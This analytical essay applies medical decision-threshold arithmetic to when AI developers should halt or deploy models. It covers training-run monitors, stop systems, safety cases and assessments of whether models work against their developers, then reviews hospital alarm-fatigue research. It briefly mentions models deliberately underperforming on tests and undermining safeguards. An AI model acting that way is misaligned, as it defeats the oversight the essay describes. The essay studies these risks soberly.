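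Halts, like medical treatments, often work only partly. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, add the effectiveness of the treatment to the formula. If a halt prevents only a share e of the loss, perhaps because a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model, the break-even probability rises from C/L to C/(e × L). When C/L is 1 percent, a halt that prevents half the loss is justified only if the probability is above 2 percent.

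Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the loss. A developer could make the same mistake. Suppose one misaligned model in ten would cause a loss of 1,000. If "dangerous" means being misaligned, L is the average loss from such models, which is 100. If "dangerous" means causing the damage, L is 1,000 but p is ten times smaller. Either definition works, but combining the smaller p with the smaller L would understate the risk tenfold.

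### A worked example

Suppose C is 1, L is 100 and p, the share of models that are dangerous, is 0.2 percent. The developer's test has a d′ of 1.5, in the middle of the range that Scurich and colleagues give for most diagnostic tests. The scores of safe and dangerous models follow normal curves of equal width.

The required likelihood ratio is 499 × 1/99, or about 5. With these curves, a score x standard deviations above the average safe model has a likelihood ratio of e^(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to 5.04 and solving for x gives the threshold:

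t = ln(5.04) / 1.5 + 1.5 / 2 = 1.08 + 0.75 = 1.83.

The hit rate is then Φ(1.5 − 1.83), about 37 percent, and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−1.83), about 3.4 percent. Applied to 10,000 models, the policy has these results on average:

| | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Halted | 7 | 337 |
| Deployed | 13 | 9,643 |

Only 7 of the 344 halts, about 2 percent, stop a dangerous model, and the developer still deploys almost two thirds of the dangerous models. Even so, no other threshold would do better with this test. The total loss from halts and misses is about 1,600, compared with 2,000 for deploying every model and 10,000 for halting every model.

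A developer embarrassed by its record might decide to halt only when danger is more likely than not. The required likelihood ratio would then be 499, and the test would catch about one dangerous model in 2,900. False alarms would be rare because the developer would hardly ever halt, and the total cost would return to almost 2,000, about the same as without testing.

### When halting becomes the default

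If the base rate is instead 2 percent and everything else stays the same, the probability of danger is above the break-even 1 percent before any test, so a developer with no evidence should halt. The likelihood ratio required to halt falls to 0.49, so to deploy, the developer needs a score at least twice as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one.

| Base rate | Best choice without a test | Required likelihood ratio | Hits | False alarms | Share of halts that stop a dangerous model |
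|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Deploy | 5.0 | 37% | 3.4% | 2% |
| 1% | Either | 1.0 | 77% | 23% | 3% |
| 2% | Halt | 0.49 | 89% | 39% | 4% |
| 10% | Halt | 0.09 | 99% | 80% | 12% |

At a base rate of 0.2 percent, the developer deploys unless the test shows danger, meaning that the result raises the probability of danger above 1 percent. At a base rate of 2 percent, it halts unless the test rules danger out, meaning that the result lowers the probability below 1 percent. Both rules come from the same formula with the same costs here, although people often argue about them as a matter of principle, as if one were reckless and the other timid.

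The base rate matters most for middling scores. If a model scores between 0.28 and 1.83, a developer who puts the base rate at 0.2 percent would go ahead, while one who puts it at 2 percent would stop. About 36 percent of safe models and 52 percent of dangerous ones fall in that range.

A larger loss also reverses the default. L might rise from 100 to 1,000 if the next model were much better at breaking into computer systems. With the base rate back at 0.2 percent, the break-even probability would then fall to 0.1 percent and the required likelihood ratio to 0.50, almost the same ratio as when the base rate rose tenfold. The developer would now need evidence of safety before deploying, even though it had learned nothing new about the model's aims. This is a reason to tie safety rules to a model's capabilities, even when the worry is about its aims.

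Testing also involves some loss, so Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, set two cutoffs for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower cutoff, and should treat without testing above the upper one. Testing is worthwhile only between them, where the benefit of possibly changing the decision outweighs the loss from the test. If the loss from the test in the worked example is 4 percent of the loss from a halt, testing is worthwhile at base rates from about 0.2 percent to about 16 percent.

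The test is most useful near the base rate at which the default action changes. According to the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, a forecast's relative value is greatest when the base rate equals C/L, and that maximum is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the example, the test provides 55 percent of the value of perfect knowledge at a base rate of 1 percent, but only 20 percent at 0.2 percent and 9 percent at 10 percent.

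### How developers set the burden of proof

Leading AI developers mostly base their rules on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could create entirely new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must also be in place during development. A model can reach either level without showing any sign of misbehaviour. Two abilities more closely related to misalignment, deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards, were among the framework's "research categories", for which OpenAI was developing threat models and evaluations.

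The rule does not specify whether a developer should wait for proof that a model has reached a level or act unless there is evidence that it has not. In 2026 OpenAI took the second approach. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. After 25 days of further testing, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical level. Among other things, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into a working attack. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have spent more than three weeks working with a model at the highest danger level under the weaker controls.

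One confirmed case is weak evidence of how often such precautions are needless. The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability. Taken literally, it applies to every model, since no test can reduce the probability of danger to zero. A developer that uses the phrase as a rule must have some probability in mind below which it treats the danger as ruled out, and outsiders can't judge the rule without knowing that probability.

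OpenAI applies a similar rule on a much smaller scale. Monitors watch its more capable models while they train or take tests with access to tools. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Stopping one training job for an afternoon costs far less than cancelling a product, so the formula gives a much lower threshold for halting. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a job's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

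By late September OpenAI wanted to extend the burden of proof to training itself. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems pose no unacceptable risk. OpenAI called the full safety case an "aspirational north star" and conceded that AI developers would struggle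 to match the rigour of aviation.

A developer making a safety case is in the position shown in the 2 percent row of the table above. The developer needs evidence that lowers the probability of danger, and a weak test provides little. A test with a d′ of 1.5 would lower that probability from 2 percent to 0.1 percent only if the model scored lower than 90 percent of safe models. Safety cases therefore usually combine tests with safeguards that would reduce the damage. If containment cuts L from 100 to 10, the break-even probability rises from 1 to 10 percent, so the developer needs less evidence from the tests.

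Both kinds of argument appear in the work that Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, agreed in November to do inside OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will assess. Three bear on the probability that the models work against their developers: that training gave them no incentive to do so, that strong tests do not provoke it, and that they have not tried it in internal use. The fourth is that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Being able to detect it would reduce the damage if the other three claims were false. Without that ability, the evidence that no attempt has occurred is much weaker, because one may have gone unnoticed.

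In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public. The company acknowledged that this slows its releases and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had shelved.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how developers' earlier policies set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards proved insufficient. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in that situation, and under its new policy it would not do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer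 releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

The formula gives some support to both clauses. If a rival's model would do 90 percent of the damage anyway, a halt prevents only a tenth of the loss, and the break-even probability rises from 1 to 10 percent. But the rival can use the same argument, and if both companies act on it, neither halts, even though each would prefer that both did.

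OpenAI's latest proposal tries to keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of December 1, describes the plan by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president. Every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, under common standards, each time its models were about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the levels. Capability would be measured partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

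### Ninety-nine false alarms

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, uses the same arithmetic to defend people who raise alarms. The boy in the fable lied about the wolf, but Grace observes that people now speak of "crying wolf" when someone was honestly alarmed about something that turned out fine. When people have asked her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf about an early GPT model, she has been tempted to say that nobody did. She thinks this answer concedes too much, because it implies that a single warning that didn't come true would be shameful.

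Grace argues that warnings concern bad events, so they are worth giving while the event is still improbable. Most warnings should then be false alarms, even if the person giving them is right about the odds. If losing a flock to wolves is a hundred times as bad as responding to a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. Grace acknowledges that this reasoning could excuse an alarmist indefinitely. She proposes keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them, which would distinguish someone who is right 1 time in 50 from someone who is right 1 time in 5,000.

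The limit of 99 false alarms for each true one follows from the break-even probability. Ninety-nine false alarms and one true alarm cause a total loss of 100, which equals the loss that the true alarm prevents. The worked example has about 45 false alarms for each true one, well within the limit.

But 99 false alarms for each true one is the right limit for the weakest alarm worth raising, and a whole record should be better than that. In the example, a model that only just reaches the threshold has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, but the average for halted models is about 2.2 percent because most score higher. If the developer took Grace's figure as a target for its whole record and lowered the threshold to 1.14, it would halt 64 percent of dangerous models and 13 percent of safe ones, with 99 false alarms for each true one. The total cost would be 2,000, the same as if it had never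 tested anything. A record of 99 to 1 therefore means that the alarms as a whole brought no net benefit and that the weaker ones should not have been raised.

### What a halt gives up

One objection to Grace's comparison is that it makes halts seem less disruptive than they are. In the fable, a false alarm only makes the villagers walk up a hill. OpenAI says that its 11-day pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and Help Net Security reports that the company's tighter security caused significant costs and delays to research. OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some of its users' legitimate work, including defending computer systems against attack. If each halt lasted six weeks, 99 false alarms would add up to more than 11 years of delay.

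Halting can also deprive a developer of information. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways its pre-deployment tests had not covered. The company found the failures only because staff were using the model. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited use. If it had refused any use until the tests were complete, it might never have learned which tests were missing.

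All of these costs belong in C, so they are a reason to estimate C honestly, not to change the rule. If a halt in the worked example costs 10 instead of 1, the break-even probability is 10 percent and the required likelihood ratio is 55. The developer would then halt about 4 models in 10,000 instead of 344, and would catch fewer than 3 percent of the dangerous ones. Two people who put the cost of a halt at a tenth and a hundredth of the cost of a disaster will therefore rarely agree on how to respond to a warning.

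The 11 years of delay are less worrying than they sound, because a company that tests ten models a year at a false-alarm rate of 3.4 percent would needlessly halt about one every three years and take nearly 300 years to reach 99 such halts. The objection is stronger when the base rate is 2 percent, because the false-alarm rate is then 39 percent and the same company would halt about four safe models a year. A better test, with a d′ of 3.0, would lower that rate to 10 percent.

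Developers can also reduce C by making the halt more limited. OpenAI's limited internal use of the long-running model exposed far fewer people than a public launch would have, so L was smaller and the company could allow that use on weaker evidence of safety. In a staged release, developers apply the formula again at each stage, with a larger L and better evidence each time.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

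If L has no upper limit, C/L can be arbitrarily small, and the rule seems to justify any precaution. A lecture note from the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* lists a small chance of a catastrophic event among the problems with the cost-loss rule. Philosophers discuss an extreme version as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets money from someone by promising or threatening something so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the sum demanded.

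The worked example shows how this could go wrong for AI. Someone who thinks that a misaligned model could kill everyone might set L at 10 million. With the base rate still at 0.2 percent, the developer could deploy a model only if a safe model were at least about 20,000 times as likely as a dangerous one to produce its score. Only about one safe model in 400 million would pass, so the test would be useless and the developer would in practice never deploy anything.

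Part of the answer is that the loss from a permanent halt is much greater than 1. C was the loss from delaying one model, but a rule that stops every model means giving up the technology, including the diseases it might have cured. A halt might also cause vast losses by handing the lead to a less careful developer or leaving people without a defence against the next pandemic. Anyone who counts remote catastrophes from deploying must also count those from halting, and the two may partly cancel.

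The stranger in the story also offers no evidence, because a liar would be about as likely to make his threat as someone who could carry it out. The threat's likelihood ratio is therefore near 1. A misalignment test, by contrast, has measurable error rates, and the case for halting at a 1 percent risk does not depend on tiny probabilities. When the loss is fixed and the danger gets rarer, the formula requires stronger evidence and fewer halts. Stephenson shows that for extremely rare events, a warning system is better than doing nothing only if it issues warnings much less often than the events occur. In the worked example with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer would halt fewer than one model in 10,000.

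These replies deal with one-sided accounting and with threats that have no evidence behind them. They do not provide a value of L for a developer that really believes a model could end human civilisation. In that case the formula only restates the disagreement, because two people with different values of L will draw opposite conclusions from any existing test.

Stephenson also gives a reason to be more cautious than C/L implies. The rule minimises the average loss, but an organisation that one bad outcome could ruin may care more about the worst cases. In his example, a user receives 30 daily forecasts of a hazard that occurs once a month on average, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. The average cost is lowest when the user accepts false alarms on 8 percent of the days without the hazard. To limit the loss in a very bad month, the user should accept them on 23 percent of those days,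 which raises the hit rate from about 47 to 75 percent. The loss from a dangerous AI model is presumably much harder to recover from than the loss from a month of frost.

### Who pays and who is protected

The formula assumes that one party bears both C and L. A developer bears nearly all of the commercial cost of a halt and perhaps a small part of the damage from a dangerous model. If it expects to bear a tenth of the damage, its break-even probability is 10 percent when society's is 1 percent. Even with correct calculations, it would halt 4 models in 10,000, whereas the public interest calls for halting 344.

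In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi argues that some expected damage from OpenAI's training runs would be acceptable if the possible damage were well within the company's means and it actually compensated the victims, but that no such payment is possible if the damage might be catastrophic. He quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who does not accept even compensated damage. Heelan thinks a company should guarantee that its training will not interfere with anyone else's systems, and that any difficulty this causes is the company's problem.

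The people a halt protects can misjudge the ratio in the other direction, because they don't bear the developer's losses. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. He claimed in the filing that "the equities here could not be more one-sided". They look one-sided if one ignores the revenue, the jobs and the product's usefulness to people in Florida.

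Medicine has the same difficulty, since a doctor and a patient may weigh a side effect differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues include this in the formula by multiplying the harm of treatment by how much the patient minds it relative to the disease. Scurich and colleagues call the acceptable trade-off between the two errors an inherently subjective value judgement. Patients, though, mostly decide about their own bodies. Liability law could bring a developer's L closer to everyone's L, as long as the damage is small enough to pay for. For larger risks, somebody other than the developer would have to set the ratio. OpenAI seems to accept part of this, since it has called for mandatory national safety requirements (The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

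Grace's villagers have this problem as well. One reply to her essay describes a case in which the shepherd's possible loss is a hundred times the burden an alarm places on him, while for his neighbours, who do the running, it is only ten times. An alarm with a 2 percent chance of being true is then worth raising for the shepherd but not worth answering for the neighbours. They would have good reason to stay in bed even if they understood the odds and had never grown tired of the alarms.

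## Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital nurses can hear more than a hundred alarms in a shift, and researchers have tried to find out whether the number itself makes their responses worse. A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit. Most of these alarms call for no action. Alarm fatigue means slower or missing responses after exposure to many such alarms, although Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* that the field has no agreed definition.

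*A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) cites 98 serious alarm-related incidents, 80 of them fatal, in the 2009 to 2012 records of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration counted 566 alarm-related deaths from 2005 to 2010. But "alarm-related" covers more than alarm fatigue. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) describes two deaths in which no alarm sounded because the alarms or the monitoring equipment were off.

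### Why a nurse may not come

The term alarm fatigue runs together sensory overload, learned distrust and sensible triage.

Sensory overload occurs when so many sounds compete for a nurse's attention that the nurse doesn't notice an alarm. In a case reported in the news in 2010, a patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

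Nurses with learned distrust hear the alarm but give it little weight because so many earlier ones were false. Ali and Alharbi surveyed 216 nurses in Makkah, Saudi Arabia, for *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (2024), and 56 percent said false alarms had reduced their trust.

In sensible triage, a nurse judges that a particular alarm can wait. For *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 nurses and nurse managers at a hospital in Beijing. Most of the nurses said that how quickly they respond depends on the alarm's possible consequences.

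In signal detection terms, overload reduces discrimination, because the nurse can no longer tell dangerous alarms from harmless ones. Distrust raises the nurse's threshold for responding to any alarm. In triage, the nurse uses good discrimination to respond quickly to the alarms that are likely to matter and slowly to the rest. An observer in the corridor sees the same unanswered alarm in all three cases.

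One nurse manager in Beijing said that she sometimes pays less attention to alarms because harm from them seems rare. That may be a fair reading of her experience, but harm would also seem rare if her colleagues had been reaching the dangerous cases in time. She may not know which explanation is right.

Shah and Senapati consider "conditioned inattention" the most dangerous form of alarm fatigue. After thousands of uneventful alarms, staff implicitly assume that any given alarm is unlikely to be life-threatening. This assumption is correct for the average alarm, although Shah and Senapati call it a cognitive bias. It becomes a mistake when the type of alarm or the patient makes danger much more likely than average.

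### Correct alarms that need no action

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) call an alarm valid if it correctly identifies the patient's physical state. A valid alarm is actionable if it leads to treatment or a bedside consultation with another clinician, or if it should have but staff missed or misread it. The paper avoids calling alarms "true" or "false" because other researchers use those words in different ways.

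The team applied these definitions to 2,445 alarms at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, leaving out technical alarms such as those for faulty equipment. The table gives the share of alarms in each group.

| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 24.4% | 61.1% |
| Valid, but no action needed | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Actionable | 12.9% | 1.0% |

An intensive-care alarm had a predictive value of 76 percent for an abnormal reading and 13 percent for a condition that needed a response. The gap was widest for heart-rate alarms. The child's heart rate was outside the limits in 95 percent of them, but only 1 percent needed a response.

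The two units also need different remedies. Perfect sensors would have removed only about a quarter of the intensive-care alarms, and most of the rest came from limits that did not suit the patient. On the ward, most alarms were wrong, and better measurement would have removed them.

The international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, has drawn a similar distinction since 2020, as Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) explain in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*. Under the standard, an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a patient's physical decline, and the time depends on the alarm's priority.

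Intensive care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin produced more than 13 million alarms in under two years, too many to review by hand. Klopfenstein and colleagues, who work there, wrote rules that label an alarm as actionable if the patient's record shows a suitable change in medication or breathing support soon afterwards. This is practical, but it measures what staff did rather than what they should have done. If staff ignore an alarm that they should have answered, the record shows no treatment and the alarm counts as nonactionable. A hospital with severe alarm fatigue could therefore appear to have hardly any alarms worth answering. Bonafide and colleagues avoided this problem by filming the patients and having physicians review the alarms, including those that staff had missed.

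### A month of alarms in San Francisco

Nurse scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units throughout March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

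Four of the researchers then compared 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms with the stored recordings and judged 88.8 percent of them false. The share varied greatly with the type of alarm. It was 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, 67 percent for asystole, in which it stops, and 97 percent for a slow rhythm called ventricular bradycardia. A nurse who knew these figures would have good reason to respond faster to an alarm for ventricular fibrillation than to one for ventricular bradycardia.

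A single patient with weak electrical signals caused 45 percent of these rhythm alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the other patients' alarms were false too, so the overall finding does not depend on that patient.

Many of the correct alarms were still for episodes that needed no treatment. The researchers confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, but 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168 episodes, only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. A 30-second delay before the alarm sounded would have prevented almost all the rest, but the researchers considered that too long for a patient whose heart was failing. They thought a 10-second delay would be reasonable and would have removed 85 percent of the correct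 alarms.

Poorly chosen thresholds caused some of the excess. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, and the alarm limit was 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor produced about 211 alarms an hour for six days. Monitors also produced excess alarms because they were poor at distinguishing real emergencies from false ones. In 91 percent of the false alarms for asystole (a stopped heart), a heartbeat was plainly visible in at least one of the seven electrical signals the monitor was already recording. Software that used all seven could have avoided many of these alarms without missing more stopped hearts.

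The team counted alarms but did not observe how nurses responded to them. Its figures show that staff had good reason to distrust the alarms, but not whether that distrust delayed their responses.

### Filming the nurses

People in laboratory experiments soon learn to ignore alarms that are often false, but in 2015 there was little evidence that this happened in hospitals. Bonafide and colleagues looked for evidence by filming 36 nurses for 210 hours, with up to six small cameras in each patient's room. They recorded 5,070 alarms. Of the alarms for clinical conditions, 87.1 percent in intensive care and 99.0 percent on the ward were nonactionable.

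The team then measured how long nurses took to enter or look into the room after potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was there. It grouped these alarms by the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to 50 percent and 90 percent of the alarms in each group.

| Recent nonactionable alarms | Intensive care, half | Intensive care, 90% | Ward, half | Ward, 90% |
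|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, responses slowed throughout. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. These results are consistent with alarm fatigue, but there are other possible explanations. A child who sets off many alarms may also need more care, or the nurse may have been busy with another patient. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. In intensive care, only 27 alarms were in the group that followed the highest number of recent alarms.

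The comparison could also reflect triage. The earlier alarms all came from the same patient, so a nurse who had found the child well each time the monitor sounded over two hours had some evidence about the next alarm.

The same group published a larger study in 2017, with 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, about one in 235. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) gives the average response time as more than 10 minutes. This time the researchers had enough data to examine several influences on response time together. The table gives their estimates of the average response time in minutes.

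| Faster responses | Minutes | Slower responses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has two or more | 10.6 |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse has a year or more | 8.8 |
| Patient had an earlier alarm that needed intervention | 5.5 | Patient had none | 10.7 |
| Second hour of the shift | 6.1 | Eighth hour | 14.1 |

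The number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours, which was linked to slower responses in the 2015 study, showed no association with response time in the second study. Nurses with a single patient responded three times as fast as the others, so workload may well have caused some of the earlier pattern. The second study was not an exact repeat, however, because it took place in a single inpatient unit, and the clearest slowing in the first was in intensive care.

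Nurses responded to alarms for lethal rhythms about nine minutes sooner than to other alarms. The estimate is imprecise, but even the low end of its range is about three minutes. The nurses could evidently distinguish these alarms and prioritized them, which fits triage much better than overload or a general distrust of monitors. They also responded sooner to a child who had already needed help, which was a reasonable use of that evidence.

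Nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, which credits them with great skill at predicting which alarms would matter. That is impressive when only one alarm in 235 is actionable, but the sample is small. Even if none of the 50 responses was dangerously late, the true share of late ones could be as high as 6 percent. The definition of "actionable" may also make nurses look faster than they are. If a nurse arrives within 30 seconds and gives oxygen, the alarm counts as actionable, but if the child recovers before anyone comes, a reviewer may well decide that the alarm needed no response.

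Azizeh Sowan and Charles Reed, two nurse researchers quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, were less reassured. They called the response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital and expected worse ones at hospitals with fewer resources.

Some delay is unavoidable at these alarm rates. The filmed patients averaged 21 alarms an hour, so a nurse with three such patients would hear about 64. Checking them all at a minute each would take more than the whole hour, although some sound while the nurse is already in the room. Considered individually, nearly all these checks are worthwhile, because missing an actionable alarm is surely more than 235 times as bad as wasting a minute. But a nurse who is checking on one child can't attend to another, so as alarms become more frequent, each check is more likely to delay help for another child, and a nurse who treats every alarm as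 urgent will sometimes be with one patient when another needs them more.

This does not rule out fatigue that builds up over years, because the researchers counted only the nonactionable alarms of the previous two hours. New nurses' faster responses could mean that they have built up less fatigue or, more simply, that they have not yet learned which alarms can wait.

### What nurses report and what clocks record

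Later research relies heavily on nurses' self-reports. A November 2026 review by Bråberg and colleagues found 13 studies of how alarms affect intensive-care nurses, and included studies regardless of quality. In one, 93 percent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In another, 81 percent said that alarms added to their workload. These answers are good evidence of strain on nurses, which matters in itself, but weaker evidence about patient safety. A nurse who silences a hundred harmless alarms and answers the one that matters could truthfully give the same answer as a nurse who misses it.

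In Ali and Alharbi's survey, nurses who reported that under 30 percent of alarms were nonactionable had an average fatigue score of 27.6, while those who put the share above 70 percent averaged 35.4. But the nurses reported both their fatigue and their estimates in the same questionnaire, and an exhausted nurse may well give a higher estimate of how many alarms are nonactionable. The researchers also sought out nurses who had had problems with alarm sounds, so the sample probably overstates how common fatigue is.

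Direct measurements suggest a milder effect. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) collected 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments and measured how long staff took to confirm each one. The median was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. Confirmation slowed as alarms became more frequent, by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour for high-severity alarms and by one second for about every 5 extra for low-severity ones.

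The busier departments averaged 120 alarms an hour. If the relationship holds over that range, doubling the rate would delay responses by about one second for serious alarms and 25 seconds for minor ones. Staff under pressure seem to have let the minor alarms wait, as good triage requires. However, staff can confirm an alarm without examining the patient, and the rare alarm that nobody answers for half an hour barely affects a median.

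### Do fewer alarms lead to better care?

Hospitals can make their monitors quieter. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* cites a project by Lewis and Oster in which alarms fell by 31 percent after staff adopted CEASE, a package of alarm-management practices. The San Francisco hospital switched one type of rhythm alarm from sound to text because guidelines recommend no treatment for that rhythm. It expected the change to reduce audible alarms by over 4,000 a month.

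It is much less clear that nurses then respond better. Klopfenstein and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody knew whether reducing nonactionable alarms would reduce alarm fatigue or improve responses. The reminder study, published in September 2026, found that response times fell by 15 to 23 percent among nurses who received a simple reminder about alarm management, but did not improve in a comparison group without the reminder. The researchers did not measure the number of alarms, so they cannot say whether fewer alarms contributed to the faster responses.

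In an earlier study, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), the share of effective responses rose from 39 to 47 percent after nurses received a manual. A response was effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it and either dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Because the study was a before-and-after comparison, other changes on the unit could explain the increase, and more than half of the responses were still ineffective afterwards. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review from August 2026, found only nine eligible studies since 2021, including cross-sectional and qualitative studies and another review.

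None of these results shows that fewer patients died or came to harm, partly because the important events are rare. The Philadelphia videos contained one actionable alarm per 11 hours. If staff responded dangerously late to one in 50 of those alarms, researchers would see one such delay in about 550 hours of video, and they would need many thousands of hours to show that a new policy had halved the rate.

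Reducing alarms can also lead to more missed emergencies. An earlier analysis suggested that lengthening the delay before an oxygen alarm from 5 to 15 seconds could remove 70 percent of such alarms, but it contained no data on how the longer wait would affect patients. Shah and Senapati propose a hospital-wide system of better settings, backup staff and automatic escalation. They acknowledge that badly chosen alarm limits could hide real emergencies and that nobody has yet tested the whole system.

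### Overridden prescribing alerts

Doctors meet a similar problem when they prescribe drugs. Prescribing software compares each order with the patient's record and displays an alert when it finds a problem, such as a drug interaction or an allergy. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Overrides are common, and people often treat a high override rate as proof of alert fatigue.

A high override rate alone does not prove alarm fatigue. Suppose a doctor overrides 95 of 100 alerts. If only the other five mattered, every override was correct. If ten mattered, the doctor dismissed at least half of the important alerts. Many alerts are accurate but require no action. For example, two drugs may interact, but the same alert can appear at every renewal for a patient who has taken both safely for years.

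Responses to prescribing alerts are easier to check than responses to bedside alarms. The doctor sees the reason for the alert on the screen, and the software can store the doctor's decision, so a reviewer can later compare each override with the patient's record and count the wrong ones. Hospitals can also vary how forcefully an alert interrupts. Ali and Alharbi describe work at the King Faisal Specialist Hospital in Jeddah that classified alerts by intensity as active or passive. An active alert usually stops the doctor until they respond, while a passive one only appears on the screen.

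### Nurses and AI developers

Some staff at AI companies respond to alarms much as nurses do. At OpenAI, for example, some have 30 minutes to check a security alert from a training run. If such alerts are frequent, these staff could become overloaded and come to distrust the alerts, as nurses do with alarms. The company could check for this by recording how long each response took, whether the alert was valid and whether it needed action.

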